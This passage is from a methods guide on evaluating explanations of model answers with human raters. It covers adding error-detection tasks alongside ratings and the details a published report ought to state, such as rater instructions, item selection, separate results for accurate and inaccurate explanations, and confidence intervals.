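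Adding more rating questions is the cheapest way to try to separate persuasion from quality, but probably the least useful. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, written explanations were rated higher than highlighted words on all six qualities, but the scales overlapped so much that the researchers called any ranking of the six gains by size provisional.

The best addition to most studies is a task with a right answer. After the ratings, the same people could read eight new explanations and say whether each contains a false claim, with a small payment for every correct response. The ratings should come first because people who have just been hunting for errors may rate more harshly. Researchers can then compare how often people flag accurate and inaccurate explanations, using d-prime if they want a single number. If the explanations are about a model's answers, a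 task could test whether readers can predict what the model will answer.

Schuff and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour as well as collecting ratings, because one can't replace the other. They cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and others in which people preferred one decision aid but performed significantly better with the other. Results from simplified tasks in that experiment also didn't carry over to real decisions, which is a reason to avoid tasks that are too artificial. A planted error in two sentences about ice is easier to find than an unplanned one in a page of medical advice.

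### What the published report must state

Most papers omit many of the details readers need. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers from language conferences in which people had rated long machine-written texts. The median paper reported 7 of 20 basic details, and none reported all 20. Although 98 percent named the qualities they measured, only about half included the instructions for raters. Nine percent reported statistics such as confidence intervals or significance tests, and none had calculated in advance how many ratings they needed. Reporting is probably even less complete than these figures suggest, because a paper got credit for giving any information about a detail.

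Researchers can avoid many of these omissions by filling in a standard form before they collect data. Belz and Thomson (2024) provide one in *HEDS 3.0* that covers the systems, the sample of texts, the raters, the definition of each quality and the ethics of the study. They also ask for a power analysis in every study. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) uses 20 questions from an earlier version, including questions about what raters see and how freely they can choose when and how fast to work. Researchers can still change their plans. Väth and colleagues kept participants who hadn't finished, contrary to their published plan, but they said so and showed that the results were much the same without those people.

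For ratings of explanations, readers need at least the following:

- The exact question and scale, and whether raters saw the answer, the alternatives and any sources. If the researchers told raters to assume the answer was right, the paper must say so.
- The number of items and how the researchers chose them, how many explanations were inaccurate, who checked this, and how long the texts were.
- The total number of raters, who they were, how many texts each one scored, their training, time and pay, and whose ratings the researchers excluded. Of 49 crowdsourced studies that Steen and Markert surveyed, only 6 described fully how they had divided the texts among raters.
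- Separate results for accurate and inaccurate explanations. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, overall accuracy fell by less than two points while correct rejections of wrong answers fell by more than 12.
- Separate scores for each quality. One system in Schuff and colleagues' study came third among the real systems on usability ratings and last on a measure of how well its explanations matched its answers.
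- Differences in scale points with confidence intervals, and the statistical model that produced them. Standardised effects can mislead, because averaging makes them larger. The same effect in Brysbaert and Stevens's data was 0.09 standard deviations for single responses and 0.87 for averages over 420 words.

With the spreads assumed earlier, the ice study's main result would read: "Accuracy raised ratings by 1.2 points in plain explanations and 0.5 points in persuasive ones, a difference of 0.7 (95 percent interval 0.3 to 1.1; 60 raters, 40 items, 480 ratings)."
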